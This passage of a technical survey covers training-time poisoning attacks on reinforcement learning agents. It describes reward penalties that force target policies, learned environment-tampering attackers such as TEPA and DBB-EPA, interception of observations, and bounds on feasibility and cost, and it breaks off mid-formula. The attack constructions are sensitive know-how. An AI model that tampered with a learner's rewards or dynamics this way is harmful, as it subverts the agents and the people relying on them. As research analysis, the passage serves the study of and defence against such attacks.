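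In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend their analysis of a single target policy to sets of permitted actions, but only for policies that visit the same states. When policies visit different states, rewards designed to enforce one policy may make the first step of another look better, leading the agent to a state where the attack does not work. In that case, they would solve the problem separately for each candidate policy. Agents with different goals usually visit different states, so this restriction rules out many cases where a rule would be useful.

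Leaving the victim a free choice among all the acceptable policies is harder still. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, look for one reward function that makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. Sometimes none exists. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. An attacker who would be happy with either acceptable policy can still force one of them.

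### A reward function for the attacker

Attackers can also describe what they want with their own reward function. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $g(s,a,r)$, where $r$ is the reward the victim receives. If $g=-r$, the attacker wants to lower the victim's reward. If $g$ is 1 when $a=\pi^\dagger(s)$ and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants the victim to follow a target policy as often as possible. By the same logic, a rule against entering a region could be written as $g=-1$ in that region and 0 elsewhere. Unlike a hard constraint, such a function still ranks outcomes when the attacker cannot achieve full compliance.

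McMahan and colleagues model the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, the meta-MDP. In each time step, the attacker can interfere four times, with the state, the observation, the action and the reward. The meta-MDP's states record what has happened so far in the current step, its actions are the manipulations the attacker can make without raising suspicion, and its dynamics include the victim's policy. The discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$ because the attacker collects $g$ only once every four moves. Standard planning methods can then find the best attack in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can learn the attack by trial and error.

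They illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corners. Without an attack, the victim's best policy has a value of 3. The best attack on the victim's observations reduces that value to −100, the best attack on its actions to −160, and the best attack on the state itself to 0.

The victim can prepare by choosing the policy that does best against the attacker's strongest response. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other reacts. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. If the attacker can't, and the victim sees the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for tasks of fixed length. In the grid, the defended agent passes between the two unmonitored corners and still earns 3.

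All this assumes a victim with a fixed policy, so it is not poisoning in the strict sense. The construction extends to victims that react to a limited history. But a learner reacts to everything it has experienced, so the attacker's state must contain that entire history, which becomes unmanageable over a long training run. McMahan and colleagues also cover several victims at once by treating them as one victim with a joint action. The resulting attack observes all of them and responds, rather than making one fixed change that works on each.

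Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write a reward for the behaviour the attacker wants, train an agent on it, and use the resulting policy as the target for a conventional poisoning attack. In their experiments, the targets were a car that climbs the wrong hill, a two-legged robot that runs backwards and a pendulum held out sideways at 90 degrees. Training a policy to serve as the target is practical, because nobody could write out an action for every position of a robot's joints. But it also narrows the attacker's options, because many ways of running backwards would have satisfied the reward and the victim must learn the one in the target policy.

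### The same change for every goal

Suppose the attacker can alter a reward component that all the tasks in a family share, and so adds the same change $\Delta(s,a)$ to every reward function $R_g$. If $V^\pi(R)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, averaged over start states, the rule holds for goal $g$ when

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{\text{adm}}}V^\pi(R_g+\Delta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\notin\Pi^{\text{adm}}}V^\pi(R_g+\Delta)+\epsilon.$$

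Let $\mathcal F_g$ be the set of changes that satisfy this condition. An attack on the whole family needs a change in the intersection

$$\mathcal F=\bigcap_{g}\mathcal F_g.$$

Adding a goal can only shrink the set of attacks that achieve every goal, so the smallest change that works for the whole family is at least as large as the smallest change that works for its hardest goal. It may be larger, because different goals may need changes in different places, and there may be no attack that achieves them all.

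For a full target policy, linear inequalities define each $\mathcal F_g$, so each set is convex and so is their intersection. In the six-cell grid, with one task for each possible goal cell, the attacker has to satisfy 90 inequalities, because each of the six tasks has three wrong actions in each of the five non-goal cells. Standard software can still solve this easily. For a rule, $\mathcal F_g$ is a union of convex pieces, one for each compliant policy that the change could make best. With $K$ compliant policies and $N$ goals, there are up to $K^N$ combinations of pieces to consider, and Banihashem and colleagues already had difficulty with $K$.

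Economists know a similar problem as incentive design. In Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, a principal, for example an online retailer, offers bonuses to lead an agent to a set of target states. The agent has one of several known reward functions, but the principal does not know which, so the bonuses must work for all of them. Savas and colleagues obtain the same kind of intersection. Their agents are short-sighted and consider only the next reward, which makes it easy to find bonuses that are sufficient. For action $a$ in state $s$, the principal can offer

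$$C(s,a)=\max_{\theta}\Big(\max_{a'}R_\theta(s,a')-R_\theta(s,a)+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possible types of agent. This covers the largest loss that any type would suffer by taking $a$.

Finding the cheapest bonuses is much harder. If the principal fixes them in advance, which corresponds to a single manipulation, deciding whether a given budget suffices is NP-complete even in an environment without randomness. If the principal can adapt later offers to what the agent has done, the problem is PSPACE-hard. The problem becomes easier when one type demands at least as much as every other type for every action in every state. The principal can then design the bonuses for that type alone, using linear programming to find them in polynomial time.

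Agents that plan ahead need larger changes, because one step may lead to a long series of rewards. Still, there is a penalty that always works. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no agent can collect more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and subtract $c$ from the reward of every non-target action in every state. An agent that follows $\pi^\dagger$ never pays the penalty, so its value is at least 0. If it takes some other action $a$ in state $s$, it gets at most 1 now, pays $c$, and collects at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step onwards. Hence

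$$Q(s,a)\ \le\ 1-c+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ =\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-c.$$

If $c>1/(1-\gamma)$, this is negative and the target action is strictly best. Ordinary rewards never exceed 1, but the penalty must be more than 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and more than 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. For a short-sighted agent, with $\gamma=0$, any penalty above 1 is enough, which is consistent with the bonus in Savas and colleagues.

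The argument doesn't depend on the goal, the start state or the dynamics, so one table of penalties enforces $\pi^\dagger$ on every agent with the same states and actions, as long as the agent learns the optimal policy and nothing clips its rewards. Work from 2022 onwards deals with bounded rewards. An attacker who knows only the range of the rewards can't use smaller penalties. For some goal, the target policy may receive no reward, while a single deviation gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives 1 at every later step. The gain from deviating is then exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$.

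This attack severely harms most agents. If the target policy leads from cell 1 along the top row to cell 3 and stays there, agents that start in cell 1 and must reach cells 4, 5 or 6 never arrive. A target policy that circles the grid is less harmful because it passes through every cell, so every agent eventually reaches its goal. But an agent going from cell 1 to cell 4 may need five moves instead of one, and in a large environment, circling through every cell would take too long to be useful.

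A rule can avoid most of this damage. The proof still holds if the attacker penalises only the forbidden actions, as long as every state has at least one permitted action. Each agent then picks the best permitted route for its own goal. Forcing a full policy in the six-cell grid takes 18 penalties, three in each cell, while the rule "never cross from cell 2 to cell 3" takes one.

The attacker can often make the penalty much smaller as well, because it only has to exceed what each agent loses by complying. If rewards are not discounted and an agent would break the rule only once, a penalty $p$ works for every goal when

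$$p\ >\ \max_g\big(V_g^{\text{break}}-V_g^{\text{comply}}\big),$$

where the two terms are the values, before the attack, of the best route that breaks the rule and the best one that respects it.

All of this holds for goals and start states within one set of dynamics. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This result applies to their stricter aim, which requires the rewards to make all acceptable policies equally good. Putting large penalties on forbidden actions avoids the problem by dropping that requirement.

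### An illustration: avoiding a door

A made-up example shows how the goals in a family determine the size of the penalty. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 20, and there is no discounting. An agent may also stop at any time and receive nothing more, so stopping at the start is worth 0. In four tasks, the shortest route to the goal takes 6 steps and passes through the same door, so it is worth 14. Detours around the door take 8, 10 and 12 steps in tasks A, B and C, while task D has no other route to the goal. The attacker wants all the agents to avoid the door, so it adds a penalty for passing through it.

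| Task | Best option without the door | Loss from avoiding it | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 7 | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detour, worth 12 | 2 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| B | Detour, worth 10 | 4 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| C | Detour, worth 8 | 6 | Door | Detour | Detour |
| D | Stopping, worth 0 | 14 | Door | Door | Stops |

With a penalty of 5, the route through the door is worth 9, which is less than the detours in tasks A and B but more than the one in task C. A penalty of 7 makes C's agent take its detour too. D's agent keeps using the door until the penalty exceeds 14, because reaching the goal is still worth something. At 15, it follows the rule by no longer trying to reach the goal.

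The hardest task determines how large a penalty the attacker needs for the whole family. A, B and C together need a penalty of just over 6, and adding D more than doubles it. The detour agents lose nothing more when the penalty rises from 7 to 15, because they never incur it. D's agent has the largest loss, so it corresponds to the most demanding type in Savas and colleagues, and the attacker can design the penalty for D and ignore the other tasks.

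An attacker with a reward function might choose not to cover D. Suppose the attacker's reward rises by 1 for each compliant agent and falls by $k$ for each unit of penalty, because larger changes are easier to notice. Covering D means raising the penalty from 6 to 14, which subtracts $8k$ from the reward and adds 1, so the attacker does better to leave D out if $k$ is more than 0.125. Under the strict constraint, the attacker has to cover D, so D determines the size of the penalty.

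Start states affect the calculation just as goals do. Task D could have the same goal as task A but start the agent in a room whose only exit is the door. An attacker who measured the losses from only one starting point would choose a penalty too small for another.

### Required states and endless loops

For a required state, using a bonus in place of a penalty is not equivalent to requiring the agent to reach it, because the agent earns a bonus in $\Delta(s,a)$ on every visit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses such an aim in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, as $\Diamond s_A$, or "eventually reach $s_A$". If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, a formula of this kind only separates policies that satisfy it from those that don't, so returning to $s_A$ a hundred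 times satisfies it no better than going once.

In the six-cell grid, with the same rewards and discount factor as before, an agent starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 3. The attacker wants the agent to visit cell 5 on the way and adds a bonus $b$ to every move into that cell. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0.8. A route that visits cell 5 once takes four moves and has a return of $0.458+0.9b$, which is higher if $b>0.38$.

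But an agent in cell 5 can also step out and come straight back. Repeating this forever is worth

$$\frac{-0.1+0.9\,(b-0.1)}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{0.9b-0.19}{0.19},$$

and finishing the task from cell 5 is worth 0.8. The loop is better if $b>0.38$, exactly the same threshold. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent circles in and out of cell 5 for a value of 1.37 and never reaches its goal.

The two thresholds are the same because the agent's state does not record whether it has already been to cell 5. If turning off towards cell 5 is the best choice in cell 2 the first time, it is the best choice every time. The attacker could give the bonus only once per episode, but the reward would then depend on the agent's history, and the change could no longer be written as $\Delta(s,a)$. This problem does not arise in Savas and colleagues' work, because an agent that reaches a target state stays there. If the victim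 instead maximises long-run average reward, a single visit does not affect the average, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment in which this kind of reward cannot express a preference that $\Diamond s_A$ can.

For a single goal, the attacker can replace the requirement with a prohibition. If moving from cell 2 to cell 3 is penalized by more than 0.38, every worthwhile route from cell 1 to cell 3 goes through cell 5. The agent can't gain by repeating a penalty, so it passes through cell 5 once and finishes its task.

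This substitution can fail once there are several goals. For example, two agents start in cell 1, and their goals, cell 2 and cell 4, are each one move away. The attacker wants both agents to pass through cell 5 first. The agent bound for cell 4 must go right instead of down, which it will do only if the penalty on moving down from cell 1 exceeds the penalty on moving right by more than 0.38. The agent bound for cell 2 needs the reverse, so no set of penalties works for both. A bonus of more than 0.42 for entering cell 5 draws both agents off their direct routes, but they then keep circling and never reach their goals.

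## Changing the environment to reach unknown learners, from 2021

Most of the attacks from 2019 and 2020 solve an optimisation problem, so the attacker needs to know the victim's data or the original environment. From 2021, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore trained the attacker with reinforcement learning too. Their attacker changes the environment's dynamics in stages while the victim trains, and learns from experience which changes move the victim towards the target. It can therefore attack learners whose algorithm it does not know.

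### An attacker that learns by trial and error

In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) place one decision process inside another. In the inner process, the victim learns its task as usual. In the outer process, the state is the victim's current policy together with the attacker's changes so far. Each action is a further change to the environment's parameters, and the victim's learning then determines its next policy.

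The attacker changes the environment's parameters, lets the victim train for a fixed number of steps, then looks at the victim's new policy before making the next change. An attack episode ends when the victim takes the target action in every target state, or when the attacker has made all the changes it is allowed. The environment and the victim then return to their initial condition and the attacker tries again. The attacker therefore needs to restart the victim many times, which in practice requires its own copy of the victim.

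The target covers only some states. Any action the victim takes in the other states counts as correct, so the target is closer to a behaviour rule than to a full target policy.

The attacker's cost combines the victim's distance from the target with the environment's distance from its original form. Let $P_0$ be the original dynamics, $P_i$ the dynamics after $i$ changes, $\pi_i$ the victim's policy at that point and $\mu_i(s)$ the share of time it spends in state $s$. The cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which splits into two parts:

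$$c_i=\sum_{s,a}\mu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big[D\big(P_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)+\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term in the bracket measures the change to the environment, and the second measures how far the victim is from the target.

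The weights $\mu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$ count each change in proportion to how often the victim encounters it. Suppose the attacker reduces an action's chance of success from 90% to 30%. The divergence is 1.03, but if the victim takes that action in only 1% of its steps, the change adds 0.01 to the attacker's cost. A victim that has adopted the target route rarely tries its old one, so damage to the old route adds almost nothing to the cost. An agent with another goal may use that part of the environment all the time, but the cost does not include the effect on that agent.

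### Training on one learner and attacking another

Xu and colleagues tested their attack, TEPA, on a grid of 16 cells, each with its own height. The agent loses 1 point for every step, and a move's chance of success depends on the difference in height between the two cells. The attacker changes the heights to make the victim take a different route to its goal. A second grid has two goals, worth 1 and 2. The victim would normally go to the first, but the attacker wants it to go to the second. The attack's success rate is the percentage of target states in which the victim takes the target action.

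On the first grid, TEPA reached 95%, compared with 85% and 40% for two versions of adaptive reward poisoning. On the second it reached 94%, again higher than both. Unlike TEPA, the stronger reward attack had the advantage of being able to freeze the victim's action values in a target state once the victim had learned the right action there. But changes in height and changes in reward have no common scale, so the results don't show that environment poisoning achieves more for the same amount of tampering.

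In these tests, the attacker knew the victim's algorithm. To attack an unknown learner, the attacker trains its strategy on a proxy learner whose algorithm it knows, then uses that strategy on the victim. Xu and colleagues argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is optimal, while the algorithm only affects how efficiently the agent finds it.

The experiments used three algorithms. Q-learning and Sarsa both update an action value after every step, but Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of the episode and uses the total reward. The argument for transfer is not quite exact, because Sarsa accounts for the agent's random moves and can therefore settle on a different route from Q-learning.

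Xu and colleagues trained one attack strategy on each of three algorithms, Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo, and tested each strategy on victims using all three. All the strategies achieved more than 80% success within 3,000 steps. The one trained on Q-learning transferred slightly better than the one trained on Sarsa, and much better than the one trained on Monte Carlo. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to exploration and recommend a proxy that explores enough, presumably because it shows the attacker more of the situations a victim may encounter. However, they list the same 10% rate of random actions for all three algorithms. To isolate the effect of exploration, they would have had to vary that rate within one algorithm.

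The victim's algorithm also affects the speed of the attack. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats and extends these tests. Xu found that Monte Carlo victims were slower to adopt the target, probably because they update only once per episode. The timings are uncertain because the two sources differ. When the proxy and the victim used the same algorithm, the 2021 paper reported success rates of about 100% within 2,000 steps for Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo, while the thesis reports 4,000 steps for Q-learning and Sarsa and 10,000 for Monte Carlo.

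In the hardest version of the test, the attacker could not see the victim's policy either. A neural network compressed the victim's recent states and actions into five numbers, which the attacker used in place of the policy. A strategy trained on Q-learning victims eventually did as well against Sarsa and Monte Carlo victims as an attack with full knowledge, but it took longer, partly because the attacker first had to collect the victim's moves.

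These results show that TEPA can work on different learners, but in a weaker sense than in the theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues, where one fixed environment works on a whole class of learners. TEPA responds to each victim, so two victims may end up on different terrain.

### The same learners with another goal

Xu requires the proxy and the victim to perform the same task in the same environment. The strategy transfers between the three algorithms because they all search for the best route to the same goal. A different goal would change the best route for all of them, so this result is not evidence that the strategy transfers between goals.

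In the six-cell grid, suppose each step gives a reward of $-1$, without discounting, and the attacker wants agents in cell 1 to move down. The attacker raises cell 2, so that a move into it succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in place. All other moves succeed. An agent heading for cell 3 needs $1/p+1$ steps on average through cell 2, or four along the lower row. Any algorithm that finds the route with the fewest expected steps therefore moves the agent down if $p<1/3$.

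An agent heading for cell 2 needs $1/p$ steps if it moves right and $2+1/p$ if it goes around through cells 4 and 5. The attack slows this agent down, but the agent will still move right for every positive $p$, as will any other successful learner with that goal.

The poisoned terrain in Xu's thesis is also specific to one task. The ground along the target route descends from the start to the goal, while the other routes become rugged. An agent travelling in the opposite direction would have to climb. The thesis extends TEPA to groups of victims, but they all learn the same task.

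### When the environment is unknown too

TEPA needs a full model of the environment, including how each height affects each move. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) removed this requirement with a double-black-box attack, DBB-EPA. The attacker can change parameters such as height or wind and can watch the victim's states and actions, but does not know the environment's dynamics or how the parameters affect them.

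Without the dynamics, the attacker can't calculate TEPA's cost, so it learns a substitute. A neural network called an encoder turns a recorded run of states and actions, $\tau$, into a list of numbers, $z(\tau)$. Two further networks, the decoders, use this list to make predictions. One predicts the victim's action in a given state, and the other predicts the next state after a given action. The three networks train together to maximise

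$$\mathbb E_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in\tau_2}\Big(\log f_\theta(a'\mid s',z(\tau_1))+\log f_\phi(s'\mid s,a,z(\tau_1))\Big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the policy decoder and $f_\phi$ the dynamics decoder. The encoder receives one run, $\tau_1$, and the decoders must predict a different run, $\tau_2$, from the same stage of the victim's training. Memorising the first run would not be enough, so $z$ has to represent what the two have in common, which is the victim's policy and the dynamics.

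The attacker also needs recordings of the behaviour it wants, which the encoder turns into $z^*$. The cost after $i$ changes is then

$$c_i=(1-\omega)\Big(1-\frac{z_i\cdot z^*}{\|z_i\|\,\|z^*\|}\Big)+\omega\,\frac{\|e_i-e_0\|_2}{\|e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\|_2},$$

where $e_0$ holds the original parameters, $e_i$ the current ones and $e_{\text{limit}}$ their limits. The first part is smallest when $z_i$ and $z^*$ point in the same direction. But $z_i$ reflects only changes that have affected the victim's behaviour, so Xu and colleagues added the second part to measure changes everywhere. This fills the gap in TEPA's cost, because damage to places that the victim never visits now counts as well.

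On a 6 × 6 terrain, where the target was a route along the border, DBB-EPA was about as successful as TEPA. Training the attacker took 23 hours with DBB-EPA and 19 with TEPA, and the attack took about 30 seconds with either method. A strategy trained on Q-learning made Q-learning and Sarsa victims adopt the target within 500 episodes, and Monte Carlo victims had reached 80% by then.

Increasing $\omega$, the weight on environment changes, made those changes smaller but training longer. The total change in height, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, was 21.6 at $\omega=0$, 17.9 at $\omega=0.1$ and 16.1 at $\omega=0.5$. Results at each of the last two settings varied by about 2, so the second drop may be partly noise. Training took 300 episodes at $\omega=0.1$ and 800 at $\omega=0.5$.

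Xu and colleagues then tested attacks in LunarLander, a simulator in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The victims used neural networks, and the state was continuous. The attacker controlled the strength and direction of the wind, which it could change once every 80 training episodes. Its goal was to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing.

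Xu and colleagues trained one strategy on a proxy using DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, and another on a proxy using PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both strategies succeeded within two rounds of changes against DQN victims and within three against PPO victims. Both took ten rounds against victims using VPG, a simpler method for adjusting policies. The victim's algorithm mattered far more than the proxy's. Xu and colleagues suggest that VPG was slow to adopt the target because it updates its policy less often.

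Success here meant a similarity above 90% between $z_i$ and $z^*$. The attacker's own encoder produces both, and the attack works by increasing their similarity, so the similarity is not an independent measure of success. A count of how many victims hovered would be stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues do report that the DQN and PPO victims kept to the target behaviour in the original environment after training. All these tests varied the learning algorithm but not the task.

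### Forcing a route that is bad for the victim

In *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, Bector and colleagues point out that earlier environment attacks of this kind had fairly easy targets, because the target behaviour was already optimal or nearly optimal for the victim's objective and only the dynamics kept the victim from adopting it. Their own attack aims to make the victim take a route three times as long as the shortest one.

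In a rough calculation, a short route of $n$ moves takes $n/p$ steps on average if each move succeeds with probability $p$. A route of $3n$ moves takes at least $3n$ steps. The victim therefore prefers the long route only if $p<1/3$, so moves on the short route must fail more than two thirds of the time.

According to Bector and colleagues, TEPA's cost does not distinguish properly between an accurate attack with medium changes and a less accurate one with small changes. Their method, γDDPG, separates the two aims. The attacker's reward depends only on how closely the victim follows the target, and the size of the changes affects the attacker's discount factor. The attacker updates its action values towards

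$$y_i=r_i+\gamma_i\,Q\big(x_i,\sigma(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ describes the terrain and the victim's behaviour, $\sigma$ is the attack strategy, and $\gamma_i$ varies from one change to the next. In the version that worked best, $\gamma_i$ rises with the distance between the current situation and the ideal one, in which the victim follows the target route on the original terrain.

A discount factor of 0.9 gives a planning horizon of about $1/(1-0.9)=10$ changes, and a factor of 0.5 gives a horizon of two. When the situation is far from ideal, the attacker plans well ahead and considers terrains very different from the current one. As the situation gets closer to ideal, the horizon shortens and the attacker looks for improvements near the current terrain. A shorter horizon also makes the attacker depend less on uncertain predictions about the victim.

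Bector and colleagues tried four versions of this distance. Two used the victim's actual behaviour, and two used the target behaviour on the changed terrain, which measures only the attacker's effort. In each pair, one version used the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate and the other used the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two outcomes are, so ending up one cell from the expected place counts for less than ending up across the grid. The best version used the Wasserstein distance with the victim's actual behaviour.

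The attacker knew the terrain but saw only the victim's latest action in each cell, and it could make up to 15 changes. Every victim started with the same random action values during the attacker's training, and with different ones in the tests. The Wasserstein version did worse in training than the best fixed discount factor, 0.9, but in the tests it was more accurate and changed the terrain less. These tests cover unknown learners only in a narrow sense, since the victims differed only in their initial values.

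On the same task, TEPA's accuracy stopped improving after about 11,000 training episodes and had still not improved after about 20,000. Bector and colleagues ran this comparison only once because TEPA took so long to train, whereas they repeated their other experiments with four random seeds. The single run is therefore weak evidence about how often TEPA would fail.

Such attacks are harder in larger environments because, as Xu explains, more cells give the attacker more heights to choose from and leave the target states further apart. It is also impossible to record the latest action in every cell when the state is continuous. Bector's doctoral thesis, *Manipulating adaptive processes by constructive training-time attacks* (2024), addresses both problems. It uses a learned model to map a large or continuous environment to a small set of discrete states, and "macro" actions to reduce the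 number of changes the attacker has to choose between. In large discrete environments, these two additions made the attacker more efficient without reducing the attack's success.

### Altering what the victim observes

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, object that DBB-EPA offers no workable way to alter the environment's parameters. Their own attacker doesn't know the dynamics either, but it intercepts the victim's feedback and alters the reward and next state before the victim receives them, instead of changing the environment.

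When the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker replaces the next state with probability $\delta_{s,a}$. It draws the replacement at random from $S'_{s,a}$, the set of states that the action can lead to. For any state $s'$ in that set, the victim therefore experiences the dynamics

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\delta_{s,a})\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta_{s,a}}{|S'_{s,a}|}.$$

The attacker must know which next states are possible but does not need to know how likely they are. Choosing false states only from the possible ones makes them harder to notice but restricts the attack. In the six-cell grid, each action has only one possible outcome, so the attacker could change only the rewards.

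Li and colleagues use the optimisation problem of Ma and colleagues, with an added penalty on the $\delta_{s,a}$, and estimate the missing probabilities from the victim's experience. They nest one problem inside another. The inner problem finds the rewards that satisfy the Bellman equation for the action values the attacker wants, and the outer problem adjusts those values and the replacement probabilities. This avoids minimising the squared error in the Bellman equation directly, which would need two independent next states for the same state and action to give an unbiased gradient estimate. A live environment supplies only one.

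The experiment used one maze and a Q-learning victim. A move succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Each move carries a penalty of 1, grey cells carry a penalty of 5, and reaching the goal earns 10. Without interference, the victim moves right from the first cell, but the attacker wants it to move down and cross the grey cells. Averaged over five runs, the victim learned to value moving down 1 point more than moving right, which was the margin the attacker had set. The attacker did this partly by raising the reward for moving down and lowering the reward for moving right.

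If a move can only succeed or fail, replacing every next state raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, and no value of $\delta_{s,a}$ can lower it. In this maze, the attacker could therefore make the target route faster but could not make the victim's original route slower.

The method does not depend on the victim's algorithm, but the experiment used only one algorithm, one goal and one maze. It varied the penalty on replacing next states, and a higher penalty led to fewer replacements and larger changes to the rewards. The maze supplied one transition for every state and action in every round, so the victim did not have to explore. Li and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

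Unlike a change to a shared environment, their attack affects only the agents whose feedback the attacker intercepts.

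## What poisoning cannot achieve: results on feasibility and cost, from 2022

When rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any target policy by heavily penalising every other action. A system with a fixed reward range would clip such a penalty. From 2022, researchers worked out which target policies an attacker cannot force under such limits, and how fast the cost of a successful attack grows with training time.

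### Rewards with a fixed range

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study a victim that trains for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The attacker sits between the victim and the environment, where it can replace the victim's action before it takes effect, change the reward before the victim receives it, or do both. The attack cost is the total size of the reward changes plus the number of replaced actions. Every reward that reaches the victim must lie between 0 and 1 in the bounded setting, a limit that the unbounded setting removes.

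The attacker intervenes only when the victim departs from the target policy, as in the restricted attack of Rakhsha and colleagues. This keeps the cost from growing in proportion to training time.

Rangi and colleagues prove that in the bounded setting, changing only the rewards or only the actions is not always enough for an attack to succeed. Their example has two states, two actions and episodes of two steps.

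| | Reward for staying | Reward for switching to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the victim to stay in whichever state it is in. Staying in state 1 earns the victim 0.25 twice, or 0.5 in total. Switching first and then staying in state 2 earns the reward for switching plus 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for switching no lower than 0, and it is not allowed to change the 0.6, because staying in state 2 is a target action. Switching therefore earns at least 0.6 in total, which is at least 0.1 more than staying in state 1. Longer training doesn't help the attacker, since it only gives the victim better estimates of the same two totals.

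An attacker who can only replace actions does slightly better. When the victim tries to leave state 1, the attacker can let it go, for a total of 1.6, or make it stay, for a total of 0.5. Making it stay only ties with the target policy, and the attacker needs the target policy to score strictly higher. For that, the attacker would have to replace the victim's choice with an action worse than staying, and state 1 has none. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presented an attack that works on any efficient learner by changing only actions, but under an assumption that limits the choice of target policy. Without that assumption, the cost may grow in proportion to training time, or the attack may fail.

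An attacker who can tamper with both actions and rewards avoids this obstacle. Whenever the victim chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The victim ends up where the target action would have taken it, so the two choices differ only in their immediate reward. In the example, trying to leave state 1 is now worth 0 + 0.25, against 0.5 for staying. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, because the rule is the same in every state.

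### How the cost grows with training

Under the combined attack, each departure from the target costs the victim at least $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest expected reward for a target action. A victim with regret $\text{Regret}(T)$ can therefore depart at most $\text{Regret}(T)/\mu_{\min}$ times. The regret of an efficient learner grows roughly with the square root of $T$, which gives an attack cost of

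$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha}}{\mu_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ describes how the learner's regret depends on the length of an episode and $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithmic factors. Training for 100 times as long costs the attacker about 10 times as much, so the average cost per episode falls by about 90%.

No attack can succeed against every learner if the total size of its changes grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Rangi and colleagues show this with an existing algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is at most of order $\sqrt T + C^2$ when an attacker makes changes of total size $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this regret grows more slowly than $T$, and the learner still approaches its original best policy. BARBAR-RL is built to withstand corruption, so a smaller attack might succeed against an ordinary learner.

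With unbounded rewards, changing the rewards alone is enough, and the cost again grows with the square root of $T$. The attacker estimates the expected rewards as training proceeds but never learns the dynamics. It therefore assumes the worst case, in which a departure leads to the highest reward at every remaining step and the target action leads to the lowest. It then sets the reward for the departure low enough to outweigh the difference. In the two-state example, an attacker with exact estimates would replace the reward for leaving state 1 in the first step with slightly less than −0.5, although anything below −0.1 would be enough. Because the attacker doesn't know the dynamics, its penalties are larger than necessary, and they grow with the number of steps left. Compared with an attacker who knows the whole environment, this adds a factor of only $\sqrt{\log T}$ to the cost.

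The impossibility result for bounded rewards also depends on the attacker being unwilling to keep altering rewards indefinitely. An attacker could force the target by raising the reward for staying in state 1 by slightly more than 0.1 in the first step of every episode. If all episodes start in state 1, the added reward totals over 1,000 in 10,000 episodes and over 100,000 in a million.

### An exact test for an environment and a target

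Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot achieve some targets, but they don't say which. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for identifying these targets in linear MDPs, where a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state-action pair. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ for some list of weights $\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A table with a separate entry for each state-action pair is a special case.

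They call a task attackable if, for every learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that also grows more slowly than $T$. To test for this, they look for poisoned weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target the largest possible margin:

$$\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

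subject to

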